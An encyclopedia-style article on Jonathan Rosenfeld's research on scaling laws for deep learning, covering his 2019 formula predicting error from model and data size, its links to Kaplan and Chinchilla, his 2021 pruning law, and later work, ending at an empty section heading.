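# Jonathan Rosenfeld and his work on scaling laws for deep learning

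## Education, research group and collaborators

Jonathan S. Rosenfeld is a machine learning researcher who works on scaling laws for deep learning. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that estimates a neural network's error from its size, the amount of training data, or the computation used to train it. If the formula holds from small networks up to large ones, a developer can measure a few small networks and estimate how a large one would perform before paying to train it. Rosenfeld's best-known result is an early formula of this kind that uses network size and data size together. He published it as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with Amir Rosenfeld, Yonatan Belinkov and Nir Shavit, in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). Since 2021 he has worked at startups and at MIT FutureTech, a research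 group that studies progress in computing and lists him as Head of AI on its *Team* page.

### Degrees and the master's thesis

The title page of Rosenfeld's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), lists four earlier degrees. Three are from the Technion, the Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa: a BA in physics and a BSc in electrical engineering, both from 2003, and an MBA from 2011. (The page also gives electrical engineering as the subject of the MBA, which looks like a mistake.) The fourth is a 2019 master's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT. He submitted his doctoral thesis to the same department on 16 July 2021, and his doctorate is dated September 2021.

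Little of his work between 2003 and MIT is publicly documented, and the MBA is the only dated item from those years. According to Live Forever Club's *Jonathan Rosenfeld*, a short biography on a membership site, he directed large research and development teams in AI, genomics, physics and information theory, but it lists no employers or dates. At least the genomics work may have been at C2i Genomics, a company he joined after the doctorate.

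The idea behind the 2019 formula appears in his master's thesis, *On the relation between neural network size and performance* (2019), which Shavit supervised. In the abstract, Rosenfeld describes a predictable relationship between a network's size and its performance, which lets developers design small networks and still learn something about how large ones will behave. The abstract does not include the amount of training data, the other variable in the later formula. MIT's record of the thesis gives only the year, but his profile in The Org, a company directory, dates the degree to July 2019, two months before the preprint of the joint paper in September. If that date is right, the thesis is the first statement of the idea.

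### Error, size and power laws

"Performance" in the title of the master's thesis refers to generalization error, the error a trained model makes on data it was not trained on. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks. Researchers train a network on 50,000 of them and test it on the other 10,000. If the network puts 1,000 of the test photographs in the wrong class, its generalization error is 10%. Random guessing would give an error of 90%. The test photographs must be separate because a large network can memorise the ones it trained on and still do badly on new ones. For language models, the usual measure is cross-entropy, which is high when the model assigned a low probability to the word that came next.

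A network's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. A layer that connects each of 100 inputs to each of 100 outputs has 10,000 weights. Doubling the network's width gives that layer 200 inputs and 200 outputs, and therefore 40,000 weights, so the network's total number of parameters grows about fourfold. ResNet-50, a common image classifier and one of the larger networks in Rosenfeld's experiments, has 25.5 million parameters.

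A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Suppose that a network has an error of 40% after training on 1,000 examples, and that the error halves whenever the number of examples quadruples. It is then 20% at 4,000 examples, 10% at 16,000 and 5% at 64,000. Written as a formula, with $n$ for the number of examples, the error is

$$\epsilon = a\,n^{-\alpha}$$

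where $a$ is a constant and the exponent $\alpha$ is 1/2 in this example. On logarithmic axes the points lie on a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, and that is how researchers usually spot a power law. The exponent decides how much an improvement costs. With $\alpha$ at 1/4, halving the error would take sixteen times as much data instead of four. The straight line is also what makes prediction tempting: anyone who has measured its lower end can lay a ruler along it and read off the rest, provided that the line stays straight.

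### Shavit's group and the cost of computing

Nir Shavit, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, supervised both Rosenfeld's master's and doctoral theses. Shavit's earlier field was multiprocessor programming, which is about getting many processors to work on the same data without interfering with one another, and he wrote a standard textbook on it with Maurice Herlihy. By 2019 he had also co-founded Neural Magic, a company that made software for running neural networks quickly on ordinary processors, without the graphics chips that most of the field relied on. The software achieved this largely through pruning.

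Pruning means removing weights from a trained network to make it smaller. For example, one might delete the 800,000 weights closest to zero from a network of a million, then train the remaining 200,000 a little further to recover lost accuracy. The pruned network's density, the fraction of weights left, is then 0.2. *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues, 2021) cites results in which pruning shrank then-current models by a factor of two to five with no increase in error.

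People who worry about the cost of computing have reason to want a theory of network size, most simply because larger networks take more computation to train. For a fixed number of passes through the data, the number of operations in a training run grows with the product of the parameters and the training examples, so doubling both quadruples the operations. In the introduction to his doctoral thesis, Rosenfeld adds a second factor, the number of training runs, which multiplies the first. Good results take many attempts as well as large models and datasets, because developers mostly find the right settings by trial and error.

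Cheaper chips were the popular answer, and a lot of money was going into them. Rosenfeld thought they could not keep up, because the computation each task required was growing much faster than the price of computation was falling. He also described a less direct problem, an "algorithmic rut", using an earlier author's term. Engineers tune chips and software to existing algorithms, so a new algorithm runs slowly on them, few people try it, and nobody has a reason to build chips that suit it. He also argued that as each round of development becomes more expensive, so does checking an application for safety problems or social bias.

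Rosenfeld's own remedy was prediction. He compared machine learning to building before engineers understood how much load a structure could carry, and to attempts at flight before anyone understood lift. His practical point is sound, though the comparison is a little grand for a formula fitted to curves. A scaling law can save a developer the training runs otherwise needed to find out how large a network to train, though it does not make any single run cheaper. According to the thesis, those exploratory runs made up much of the cost.

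### Co-authors and funders

Two co-authors on the 2019 paper came from outside Shavit's group. Amir Rosenfeld worked on computer vision at York University in Toronto. Yonatan Belinkov works on natural language processing and held posts at MIT and Harvard at the time. According to the Israel Young Academy, he received his doctorate from MIT in 2018 and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard. The paper's experiments covered both men's fields, using six image datasets and three language datasets.

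Belinkov is now an associate professor at the Technion, where he studies the internal mechanisms of AI models to make them more robust and easier to control. He spent the 2025–26 academic year as a visiting scholar at Harvard's Kempner Institute (Lang, 2025, *Kempner Institute Welcomes Yonatan Belinkov and Daphna Weinshall as Visiting Scholars*). In May 2026 he was elected to the Young Israeli Academy (Technion, 2026, *Warm Congratulations to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov on His Election*).

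Rosenfeld and Shavit worked on the pruning paper with Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin. All four gave their affiliation as CSAIL, MIT's computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory. Carbin is a professor with a background in programming languages and systems. Frankle did his doctoral research with him on sparse networks, which have most of their weights missing. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute where Frankle has an affiliation, describes his best-known work, the "lottery ticket hypothesis", which won a best-paper award at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2019. The hypothesis is that a large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task about as well if trained alone from the same starting values. Frankle was therefore already an authority on pruning when he joined the project, though he was still a student. UX Magazine's *Jonathan Frankle*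 dates his doctorate to 2023.

Frankle and Carbin later pursued the same concern with cost at MosaicML, a company that worked on making neural networks cheaper to train. Frankle was its chief scientist and Carbin its founding adviser. The data management firm Databricks agreed to buy MosaicML in June 2023 for about $1.3 billion, according to the Kempner Institute's *MosaicML Acquisition* (2023). Frankle is now chief AI scientist at Databricks, and he told Hiner in *Why Databricks rejects AI lock-in* that he thinks of his job as being the company's "risk budget".

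For the first paper, Jonathan Rosenfeld had an Eli and Dorothy Berman Fellowship, two grants from the US National Science Foundation and support from the China-Singapore Suzhou Industrial Park. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported Amir Rosenfeld through a grant to John K. Tsotsos, and Harvard's Mind, Brain, and Behavior Initiative supported Belinkov.

The chip maker Analog Devices funded Rosenfeld for the pruning paper through a grant named "Efficient NN Model Scaling". The National Science Foundation contributed through one of its two earlier grants and a new one. The Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, also provided funding. Much of the support came as computing time, with Google and IBM giving access to their processors and MIT's Quest for Intelligence giving cloud credits. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained each of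 their CIFAR-10 networks three times to see how much the error varied by chance, but had enough computing resources for only one run of each network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

### What Hestness and colleagues had shown

Before 2019, several groups had already seen power laws between error and the amount of training data, one in medical imaging and others in language processing. The broadest study was *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu. They measured how error changed with the size of the training set in vision, language and speech, and repeatedly found a power law. This suggested that the pattern did not depend on one kind of data or one network design.

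Hestness and colleagues had a law for how error falls with more data, but a developer also has to choose a network, and the two choices interact. If the dataset grows while the network stays the same, the error falls for a time and then levels off at a value that depends on the network's size. Likewise, enlarging the network on a fixed dataset reduces the error only up to a point. A power law in data alone therefore describes the error when someone finds a suitable network for each amount of data. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that Hestness's group had to find those networks by searching over models and their settings at large scale. On this account, the law was real, but showing it required the kind of search that a developer would want a law to avoid.

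Work on the size of networks had the opposite gap. In 2019 Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le of Google used a family of image classifiers called EfficientNet to show that making a network wider and deeper and giving it higher-resolution images worked better than doing any one of these alone. They did not give a formula for how much the error would change. Other researchers compared many designs at small scale and used the best one at large scale. This common shortcut assumes, without any guarantee, that the best small design will also be the best large one.

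No single formula included both network size and the amount of data, and there was no fixed rule for enlarging the network, so a prediction did not refer to one particular model that somebody could train. A developer with 10,000 labelled photographs and some money left over therefore could not work out whether to spend it on a network four times as large or on more photographs.

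## The 2019 paper on predicting error from model and data size

Rosenfeld and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in September 2019 and presented it at ICLR in 2020. They studied what they call the error landscape, which is a network's generalization error as a surface over every combination of network size, $m$, and number of training examples, $n$. They measured points on this surface and looked for a formula with the same shape. They then fitted the formula to small networks only, to see whether it would predict the error of large ones.

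### Nine datasets and a fixed rule for growth

The six image collections were ImageNet, CIFAR-10, its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and three smaller sets of textures, aircraft and human actions. The three text collections ranged from the Penn Treebank, with about 900,000 words, to WikiText-103, with 100 million. For each dataset, Rosenfeld and his co-authors took a standard network and varied its width, changing the number of parameters by a factor of four at each step. They varied the amount of data by repeatedly halving the training set. For images they kept the proportions of the classes the same, and for text they drew sentences at random. The test set stayed the same.

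Pairing every network with every training set gave 42 to 49 combinations per dataset. The 49 for ImageNet came from seven networks, from about 6,000 parameters to 25.5 million (ResNet-50), and seven training sets, from about 19,000 photographs to 1.2 million.

Rosenfeld and his coauthors enlarged each network by a scaling policy, a rule that fully specifies the larger model. In most experiments, the rule was to multiply the width of every layer by the same factor. They also fixed the hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Searching for better settings at every size would have required the large training runs that they wanted to make unnecessary. With the policy and hyperparameters fixed, each prediction was also for one specific network that a developer could build. However, the formula describes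 the error under those settings, and a large network with better settings might have a lower error than the formula predicts.

### Deriving the formula

On every dataset, enlarging only the network or only the data brought the levelling-off already described. Before it, the error fell as a power law in whichever of the two was growing:

$$\epsilon \approx b\,m^{-\beta} + (\text{floor set by } n), \qquad \epsilon \approx a\,n^{-\alpha} + (\text{floor set by } m)$$

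Both expressions have to describe the same surface, and this nearly settles its form. Suppose that the network grows without limit. In the first expression only the floor set by $n$ remains. By the second, whatever remains must itself fall as a power law in $n$ towards some constant. The simplest function that behaves this way in both directions is a sum:

$$e = n^{-\alpha} + b\,m^{-\beta} + c$$

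The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast more data and a larger network help. The constant $b$ works like an exchange rate between parameters and examples, and $c$ is the part that neither more data nor a larger network can remove. Rosenfeld and his coauthors assumed that $b$ and the exponents stay the same across the surface, though in principle they could change. They dropped the coefficient $a$ by dividing everything by it, which they could do because the next step uses only the ratio of $e$ to another constant.

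The sum fails for very small networks and datasets. As $m$ or $n$ approaches zero, $e$ grows without bound, whereas a classifier that has learned nothing still guesses right some of the time. With ten equally common classes its error is $\epsilon_0 = 0.9$. The authors therefore wrapped the sum in an envelope, a function that holds the error at the guessing level until learning begins:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0\,\frac{e}{\sqrt{e^2+\eta^2}}$$

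(Rosenfeld and his coauthors write the same expression using a complex number.) When $e$ is much larger than $\eta$, the fraction is close to 1 and the error is near that of random guessing. When $e$ is much smaller than $\eta$, the error is roughly $\epsilon_0 e/\eta$ and follows the power laws. The constant $\eta$ therefore marks the transition between the two regimes. As the network and the dataset both grow, the error approaches about $\epsilon_0 c/\eta$, the irreducible error.

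For images the formula has five constants to fit. For text it has six, because the authors also had to estimate the guessing level.

### An invented example

Suppose the developer with 10,000 photographs in ten classes has a network of 40,000 parameters, and earlier small runs gave $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, $b = 2$, $c = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. The data term is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ and the model term is $2/\sqrt{40{,}000} = 0.01$. Adding $c$ gives $e = 0.03$. The predicted error is $0.9 \times 0.03/\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.1^2}$, or about 26%.

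| Photographs | Parameters | $e$ | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.030 | 26% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 0.025 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 0.025 | 22% |
| 40,000 | 160,000 | 0.020 | 18% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0.010 | 9% |

So quadrupling the data reduces the error here as much as quadrupling the size of the network, and either choice quadruples the computation. Doubling both also quadruples the computation but gives a slightly lower error of 21%.

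The paper derives a general condition for spending computation well. Since the cost of training grows with $m \times n$, 1% more data costs the same as 1% more parameters. The extra data lowers $e$ by about 1% of $\alpha n^{-\alpha}$, and the extra parameters lower it by about 1% of $\beta b m^{-\beta}$. If one gain is larger, the developer should shift spending towards it. The best split is where the two gains are equal, and rearranging gives

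$$\frac{b\beta}{\alpha}\,\frac{n^{\alpha}}{m^{\beta}} = 1$$

The starting point in the example meets this condition, since $2 \times 100/200 = 1$. Swapping the two numbers, to 40,000 photographs and 10,000 parameters, leaves the computation unchanged but raises the error to 30%.

The formula can also show when a network is so large for its data that enlarging it further would reduce the error only slightly. One test in the paper is whether the model term has shrunk to a tenth of the data term. With 10,000 photographs, that happens at 4 million parameters, where the predicted error is 18.5%. An infinitely large network would lower that only to 17.7%.

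### Fit and extrapolation

Rosenfeld and his coauthors measured success by relative deviation, which is the predicted error minus the measured error, divided by the measured error. They first fitted the formula to nine tenths of the combinations of model and data size for a dataset and predicted the rest, repeating this with different splits until they had predicted every combination. The mean deviation was under 1% on every dataset and the standard deviation under 5%. The standard deviation is more informative because predictions that are too high and too low cancel in the mean. For a network with a true error of 20%, a standard deviation of 5% is one percentage point.

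The quality of the fit depended little on how the authors enlarged a network or which design they used. On CIFAR-10, the fit was about as good when they added layers instead of width. On CIFAR-100, they tried two other designs, each with two training algorithms, and the spread stayed under 6%. But most of the held-out combinations of model and data size fell within the range of those used for fitting, so these tests mainly measured how well the formula interpolates.

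Predicting the error of large models from small ones is a harder test, and it is the one that matters to developers. On ImageNet, Rosenfeld and his coauthors fitted the formula using networks with at most 1/16 of the full number of parameters and at most 1/8 of the images. This gave them 20 combinations of model and data size, the largest with about 1.6 million parameters and 150,000 images. The predictions for larger networks on larger datasets had a mean deviation of 4.5% and a standard deviation of 4.7%. A similar test on WikiText-103 gave 0.5% and 1.7%, but the two results are not directly comparable because the WikiText-103 test measured error as cross-entropy.

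These predictions are good given how little computation the fit used. The largest ImageNet run took about 128 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. But only six ImageNet combinations were larger in both model and data size, so the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Extrapolation also failed when the small networks were still close to random guessing, because their errors then gave almost no information about how quickly error falls with scale.

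Rosenfeld and his coauthors admitted that they had chosen the envelope for convenience, with no theory behind it, and that they had only shown the formula to hold when hyperparameters are kept constant. They guessed that a rule for changing the hyperparameters with size would give the same form, but left the question for later. They also noted that the error eventually rises again when a network becomes too large for its dataset. Their formula cannot show this, because they required the error never to increase with size. The largest network they used, a widened CIFAR-10 model, had only about 45 million parameters.

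### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the same sum

Four months after the preprint, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported a joint formula of their own. The group, mostly at OpenAI, studied only language, but at a much larger scale: up to 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With $N$ for parameters, $D$ for tokens and $L$ for cross-entropy, their formula is

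$$L = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

If either $N$ or $D$ is unlimited, this formula reduces to a plain power law in the other, as Rosenfeld's does apart from the floor and the envelope. When both are limited, the terms for $N$ and $D$ combine differently than in Rosenfeld's, because this formula raises their sum to a power. It also has no term for irreducible error, so it implies that the loss would fall to zero if $N$ and $D$ both grew without limit. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not be right, since nobody can predict text perfectly, but they had seen no sign of the loss levelling off. Improvement was slow in any case, since with their exponent of 0.076, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many.

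They also found that changing the shape of a Transformer (the network design behind most language models), such as its depth or width, changed the loss by only a few percent when the total number of parameters stayed the same. The choice of scaling policy therefore mattered much less for these networks than Rosenfeld's group had assumed.

Their most influential result was the advice to use most of any increase in computation for a larger network, because the best network size grows as $C^{0.73}$ with computation $C$ and the data only as $C^{0.27}$. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3.

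The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and found that network and data should grow in about equal proportion. They used three methods, one of which was to fit this formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This is Rosenfeld's $e$ in different notation. It leaves out the envelope, but models of this size are so far from random guessing that including it would make little difference. The data terms differ slightly. Rosenfeld's $n$ counts distinct examples, which the network sees many times, while Hoffmann's group trained for less than one full pass over the data, so $D$ also measures the length of training.

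The rule for dividing computation between network size and data is also the same. Under Rosenfeld's condition, the best network size grows as a power of the computation, with an exponent equal to the data exponent divided by the sum of the two exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the same expression, and their fit put it at 0.46, against 0.54 for the data. They then trained a large model, Chinchilla, to check the result, a test the 2019 paper did not include. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data. It used the same computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions.

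Kaplan's answer differed partly because of a hyperparameter. According to Hoffmann's group, Kaplan's group had used the same learning-rate schedule for every length of training, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Rosenfeld and his co-authors had named constant hyperparameters as a limitation of their own work, and in Kaplan's case a fixed setting helped lead the field to build networks that were too large.

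### Who was first

"Following our work", Rosenfeld writes in his thesis, the OpenAI group presented "very similar results" for language modelling, a subset of the cases he had studied, and confirmed them at a much larger scale. The dates support that order. "Very similar" is fair for the main finding, that one smooth formula relates error to both model size and data, but less so for the details, since the two formulas differ and the OpenAI group also modelled training time and batch size. His wording does not establish that OpenAI built on his paper, and the short gap between the two papers suggests that much of the work overlapped in time.

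Chinchilla's formula is the closer match, but that doesn't prove borrowing either. Hoffmann's group presented it as a classical statistical decomposition of error, which separates the limits of the model from the limits of the data. In their related work section, they credit Kaplan's group with being the first to show that loss depends predictably on a model's size "over many orders of magnitude", and they don't mention the 2019 paper. The claim is defensible if the emphasis is on "many orders of magnitude" and on language models, but a reader could easily conclude that nobody had predicted loss from model size before 2020.

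Later reviews differ in how much space they give Rosenfeld. One survey of dozens of scaling-law papers starts the modern subject with Hestness's group in 2017 and puts Rosenfeld's joint formula next, before the expansion in 2020 and 2021. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) has separate sections on Kaplan's laws and Chinchilla's, after one called "Early days: ML loss predictability", but none of its headings names Rosenfeld. His paper introduced the additive formula first, but the better-known names belong to the groups that could afford to try it on large language models.

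### Later formulas

The envelope, which the authors had never claimed to be more than a convenience, was an obvious part to replace. In 2022 Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed an estimator called M4. Extended to both variables and written in Rosenfeld's letters, it is

$$\frac{\epsilon-\epsilon_\infty}{(\epsilon_0-\epsilon)^{\gamma}} = a\,n^{-\alpha} + b\,m^{-\beta}$$

where $\epsilon_\infty$ is the irreducible error. The right-hand side is still Rosenfeld's sum. Near the guessing level the denominator on the left approaches zero, which keeps the error from rising past $\epsilon_0$. The added exponent $\gamma$ lets the data decide how sharply the curve leaves that level, whereas Rosenfeld's envelope fixes the shape in advance.

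Ethan Caballero and colleagues went further in the same year with the "broken neural scaling law", or BNSL. It describes a curve made of several power laws with smooth joins:

$$L = E + b\,D^{-c_0}\prod_{i}\left(1+\left(\frac{D}{d_i}\right)^{1/f_i}\right)^{-c_i f_i}$$

On logarithmic axes, the curve has slope $-c_0$ well below the first break, at $d_1$, and slope $-(c_0+c_1)$ well above it. The constant $f_1$ sets how gradual the change is. Each break therefore adds three constants, and with enough breaks the formula can fit almost any curve. Caballero's group also found that a break is hard to predict from measurements taken before it, which is a problem for any extrapolation, including Rosenfeld's.

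Other changes deal with the growing shortage of new text. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, keep the three additive terms and add one for overfitting, which is zero on the first pass through the data and grows with further passes and with network size. The new term allows for a rise in error, which Rosenfeld's formula excluded. They subtract another term for the benefit of combining several networks. Extrapolated to 5 trillion tokens and a very large budget, their law gives an optimal parameter count about 7,000 times that of Chinchilla's rule. This is so far beyond the fitted runs that it is best read as showing only that the optimal network is larger than Chinchilla's rule suggests.

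### Present use

The additive formula is still in everyday use. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), a paper on making such fits cheaper, uses Chinchilla's five-constant version as one of its test cases. But developers now commonly train small models on far more data than the formula's optimum, because small models cost less to run and the optimum is based only on the cost of training.

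How people fit these laws is a weak point. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed over 50 papers on scaling and found that 45 used power laws, and that most left out details needed to reproduce their results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Chinchilla's formula predicts the loss of large models poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens. Rosenfeld's 128-fold jump in computation on ImageNet was a fairly easy test by that standard.

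Even so, the large laboratories rely on loss to track their progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic recently published internal measurements of pretraining loss, the error in predicting unseen text, for successive generations of their models. Loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

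Loss is a much weaker guide to what a model can do after further training. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Neither $n$ nor $m$ in the 2019 formula accounts for that. Results on individual tasks are also hard to predict from loss, because averaging it over a whole text hides information about them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict task results from the full spread of losses instead, with a mean absolute error of 2.04% over 66 tasks.

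## The pruning law and the doctoral thesis

The 2019 formula predicts a network's error right after training. Developers often then prune the network, because a smaller one takes less memory to store and run. By 2021 researchers had published more than 80 pruning techniques, but a developer who could accept an error of, say, 10% had no good way to find the smallest network that would achieve it. The developer could prune a large network heavily or a small one lightly, and pruning even one network could take days or weeks. In their 2021 paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues looked for a formula that developers could use to choose.

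### Iterative magnitude pruning

They studied a standard method called iterative magnitude pruning, which has four steps:

1. Train the network to the end.
2. Remove the 20% of weights closest to zero, wherever in the network they are.
3. Set the remaining weights back to the values they had at epoch 10, that is, after ten passes through the training data.
4. Train from there to the end again, and return to step 2.

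After $k$ rounds the density is $0.8^k$, which is 0.64 after two rounds and about 0.11 after ten. The method takes a lot of compute. The CIFAR-10 networks in the paper trained for 160 epochs, so ten rounds of pruning added another 1,500 epochs.

On logarithmic axes, the curve of error against density has three regions. Light pruning does almost no harm, and the error stays near that of the unpruned network, $\epsilon_{np}$. With heavier pruning the error rises along a straight line, a power law with exponent $\gamma$. Finally it flattens out at a high level, $\epsilon^{\uparrow}$, where so little of the network remains that removing more hardly matters. One expression covers all three regions:

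$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{np}\left(\frac{d^2 + (rp)^2}{d^2+p^2}\right)^{\gamma/2}$$

Here $d$ is the density, and $p$ is the density at which the straight line meets the upper plateau. The ratio of the plateau heights sets $r$, through $r^{\gamma} = \epsilon^{\uparrow}/\epsilon_{np}$. When $d$ is large enough, the fraction is close to 1 and the error is $\epsilon_{np}$. When $d$ is far below $p$, the error is $\epsilon^{\uparrow}$. The authors first tried to adapt the 2019 formula, but it had the wrong shape where the error begins to rise. They did not know why pruned and unpruned networks differ in this way.

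### One curve for many networks

A formula with new constants for every network would predict very little. So Rosenfeld and colleagues looked for networks of different shapes that had the same error after pruning. On logarithmic axes, the combinations of density and depth that gave a particular error lay on a straight line, except at high densities. The same was true of density and width. They combined the two relations into one quantity, the invariant:

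$$m^* = l^{\phi}\,w^{\psi}\,d$$

where $l$ is the number of layers, $w$ is the factor that multiplies the width, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fitted exponents. Of the constants in the first formula, only $p$ changed noticeably from one network to another, and it did so as $p'/(l^{\phi}w^{\psi})$, with $p'$ the same for all of them. The ratio $p/d$ is therefore equal to $p'/m^*$. In the middle region, $d^2$ is negligible in the numerator and $p^2$ in the denominator, which leaves

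$$\epsilon \approx \epsilon_{np}\,r^{\gamma}\left(\frac{p}{d}\right)^{\gamma} = \epsilon^{\uparrow}\left(\frac{p'}{m^*}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The unpruned error cancels in this region, so a wide network and a narrow one follow the same curve even if they start from quite different errors. More surprisingly, the amount of training data cancels too, because the law includes it only through the unpruned error, $\epsilon_{np}$. A network trained on a quarter of the photographs has a higher plateau at the start, but it joins the same curve as it is pruned further.

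Suppose that $\phi$ and $\psi$ are both 1. Doubling the width and halving the density then leaves $m^*$ unchanged, and so the predicted error in the middle region. But doubling the width makes about four times as many weights, and halving the density keeps half of them, so the wider network needs about twice as many parameters for the same error. Doubling the depth instead of the width, while still halving the density, would change neither the predicted error nor the parameter count.

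### How well it fits, and what to do with it

The joint law has five constants: $\epsilon^{\uparrow}$, $\gamma$, $p'$, $\phi$ and $\psi$. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted it to 4,301 measurements on CIFAR-10 and 274 on ImageNet. On both datasets the mean deviation was under 2% and the standard deviation under 6%. Some of that deviation is chance, since retraining the same CIFAR-10 network from different random seeds gave errors with a standard deviation of 3.4%. About 40 randomly chosen pruned networks were enough for a stable fit of the constants. The law takes the unpruned error as an input, so a developer still has to measure or predict it separately.

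Papers on pruning typically reported the lowest density at which a network still matched its unpruned error. According to the law, a developer can get a smaller network with the same error by training a larger network, which starts with a lower error, and pruning it until its error rises to that level.

Starting too large wastes parameters, though. In the middle region a target error fixes $m^*$, and the parameter count of these networks is proportional to $d\,l\,w^2$. Substituting for $d$ gives

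$$\text{parameters} \propto m^*\,l^{1-\phi}\,w^{2-\psi}$$

With $\psi = 1$, each doubling of the starting width doubles the size of the final network. The best network to start from reaches the target error in the bend between the plateau and the straight line. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the predicted minimum parameter count was within 25% of the true minimum.

The law is less reliable for networks larger than those it was fitted to. Using four small CIFAR-10 networks, Rosenfeld and his co-authors predicted the errors of the larger ones with a mean deviation under 7%, but they could not extrapolate stably on ImageNet. Light pruning often lowers the error slightly before further pruning raises it, and the formula treats the error as constant over that range. This adds a bias of only about 1% to the fit, but a small mistake at one end of a curve can become a large one at the other. On SVHN,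 a set of photographs of house numbers, the standard deviation reached 19% for one design, though repeated runs of that design also varied by 16%.

### Later laws for sparse language models

Repeated retraining is practical for a CIFAR-10 classifier. In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) name the 2021 paper as one of the two earlier works most relevant to theirs, but judge that this kind of pruning requires too much computation for large language models. They instead prune during a single training run. They train the full network for the first quarter of the computation, remove weights gradually as it trains over the next half, and train the pruned network for the last quarter. Their law is Chinchilla's, with the parameter count replaced by its average over the run. For example, a network that shrinks from 100 million parameters to 20 million might average 40 million.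 It would end with about the same loss as an ordinary network of 40 million parameters, but at half the size. On 30 runs, the law's predictions differed from the measured loss by 0.016 on average.

In *Compression Scaling Laws*, Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) use a form closer to the invariant. They multiply the parameter count in Chinchilla's formula by a factor that depends only on the density. A network with half its weights missing performs like a full network 87.1% of its original size. With three quarters missing, the figure is 62.2%. As in the 2021 law, extra size makes up for lower density, but depth and width no longer have their own exponents. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) found they could predict this factor from how accurately a sparse format reproduces random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

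The law in Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, looks most like the 2021 one, although it describes models pruned after training, without retraining. It multiplies the model's unpruned score by $P_0\,d^{\alpha}$, where $P_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The exponent depends heavily on the task. With the fitted constants, a model at half density keeps about 82% of its score on reasoning tasks but only 27% on question answering. For question answering $P_0$ is 1.45, so a barely pruned model should beat the original. The paper attributes this to fitting a power law to a curve that stays flat and then drops sharply. The 2021 formula includes a plateau to fit curves of that shape.

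The largest change concerns data. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained sparse language models on limited text, repeating it up to 16 times, and needed a law that explicitly included the amount of text and the number of repetitions. With a fixed amount of text, the lowest loss came at a density of about one half. Sparse models also gained more from repetition than full networks did. The constant that sets how slowly repeated text loses its value rose from 4.4 for full networks to 6.9 at half density. Data drops out of the 2021 law, but that simplification does not carry over to this setting, where the pruning method is also different.

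Ordinary hardware still gains little from zeros scattered through a network. For this reason, Jin and colleagues could not demonstrate any real savings in computation, and Sengupta and colleagues measured a speed-up of only about 1.2 times from removing individual weights.

### Three sources of error

The thesis combines the two papers and adds two chapters. In the first new chapter, Rosenfeld examines why error follows a power law. He treats a network as an approximation to some true function from inputs to labels, and distinguishes three sources of error. Fitting a smooth curve with straight segments is a simple example of such an approximation.

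- Realizability error arises when the model cannot represent the true function. A finite number of straight segments never matches a smooth curve exactly, though more segments come closer. This error shrinks as the model grows.
- Uncertainty error arises because the training examples are a random sample. Two samples from the same curve give two different sets of segments, even if each set passes through all of its points. This error shrinks with more data.
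- Learning deficiency is a failure of training: the segments miss the points although they could have passed through them.

Label noise adds further error that no model can remove. To find out which source of error dominates, he built a noise-free, realizable case, in which the model can represent the true function exactly. If neither uncertainty nor learning deficiency mattered, the error should drop abruptly to zero once the dataset passed some threshold. With uncertainty alone, the error should keep falling towards zero as the dataset grows, while learning deficiency should make it level off above zero.

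### The teacher-student experiment

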